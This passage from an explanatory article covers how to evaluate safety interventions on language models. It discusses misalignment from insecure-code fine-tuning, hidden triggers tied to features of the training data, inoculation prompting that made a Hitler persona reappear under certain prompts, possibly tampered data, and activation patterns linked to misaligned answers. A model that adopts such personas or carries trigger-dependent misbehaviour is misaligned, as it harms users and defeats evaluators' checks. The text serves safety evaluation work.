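A milder version of an intervention can have a larger effect on some measures than the strongest version, so testing only the strongest is not enough. In the experiments with insecure code, average misalignment with the template rose with the share of bad examples, but on some individual questions it peaked at an intermediate share and then fell. The repeat training runs make chance an unlikely explanation. Evaluators should therefore test the version they plan to release.

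Finally, the team should limit its claim to the conditions it sampled. It might report that the prompt changed the share of harmful answers by less than 1 percentage point in English, in typed messages and messages with documents. It should also report that it did not test long conversations or tool use, so that customers who use the chatbot as an agent know the result does not cover their use.

### Narrowing an endless list

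One objection is that no evaluation can test every condition. A question can be asked in any format, in any language and after any earlier conversation, so a critic can always name an untested combination. If a claim of no effect required testing every combination, nobody could make one.

Evaluators can narrow the search if they understand how the intervention works. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that a model can fit bad training examples either by shifting its behaviour everywhere or by learning to behave badly only when some feature of the examples is present. Mixing in good examples penalises the general shift, which would make the model get those examples wrong, but it does not penalise bad behaviour tied to a feature that appears only in the bad examples.

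Under this explanation, an evaluator should look at features that are common in the suspect examples and rare in the rest of the training data. For the recipes, the feature is fish, and for the insecure code it is the format of a programming task. A developer who has the training data can list such features and test a few dozen of them, instead of guessing among millions of possible prompts. Dubiński and colleagues also point to SURF, a tool that uses the structure of the training data to search for unintended behaviour.

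Which conditions to test first depends on how the intervention works. Compression methods such as GPTQ use a sample of text to decide how to round a model's weights, so their errors may be larger on text unlike that sample. An evaluator would therefore start with languages and subjects missing from the sample. The mechanism can also justify leaving conditions out. If engineers confirm that a filter runs only on uploaded images, an evaluator can skip conversations without images, because the filter can't change the chatbot's answers there.

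#### Triggers that are hard to guess

The search is harder when the cue is less obvious than fish. Another remedy, *inoculation prompting*, adds an instruction during training that makes the bad behaviour seem acceptable or expected, so that the model is less likely to adopt it in general. Dubiński and colleagues tested this on models trained on 90 questions and answers that match Adolf Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 harmless examples. Without inoculation prompting, the models called themselves Hitler in 31% of answers when asked their name in the format of those 90 examples.

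The researchers then trained ten models with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". The Hitler answers fell to 1% or less in seven of them when the instruction was absent. When it was present, the rate was close to 100% in the nine models they analysed, so the remedy made the behaviour far more common under that condition.

Prompts with the opposite meaning, such as "Never adopt any unexpected characters", also brought the persona back at substantial rates, as did some unrelated prompts that shared only a few words with the original. An evaluator who tested only prompts similar in meaning to the original would have missed these. Testing prompts with similar wording would have given a better chance of finding them. With a different inoculation prompt, however, only close copies of that prompt had this effect, so neither way of choosing test prompts is reliable.

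Developers also may not know which of their training examples are bad. Training data comes from many teams and outside suppliers, and someone could have tampered with part of it. Dubiński and colleagues acknowledge that an evaluator who doesn't know which examples are bad is unlikely to guess the cue.

#### Looking inside the model

If the same internal structure produces bad behaviour under many conditions, evaluators could look for that structure directly. Nadaf extracted a pattern from the activations of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct by giving it identical text attributed to a reckless speaker and to a cautious one. The pattern was similar for four unrelated subjects and was present before any harmful fine-tuning.

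Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on harmful examples while removing this pattern from its activations. The share of misaligned answers was 0.0%, compared with 27.7% when the pattern stayed in place. Removing a random pattern of the same size made no difference. Adding the original pattern to a model with no harmful training produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers. These results are good evidence that the pattern helps cause the behaviour in this model.

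Researchers could also use the method to test interventions that seem to have removed a problem, by adding the pattern in increasing amounts and measuring how much brings the bad behaviour back. After one of Nadaf's attempts to edit misalignment out of a trained model, the behaviour returned at the same dose as in the unedited model, so the edit had left the underlying tendency in place.

So far this evidence comes from one model of modest size. Removing the pattern during training also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the examples, so Nadaf's experiment does not separate the broad tendency from the narrow behaviour. Evaluators who use such a measure would still need to confirm that it predicts behaviour in their own model, and a low reading would not rule out bad behaviour that arises another way.
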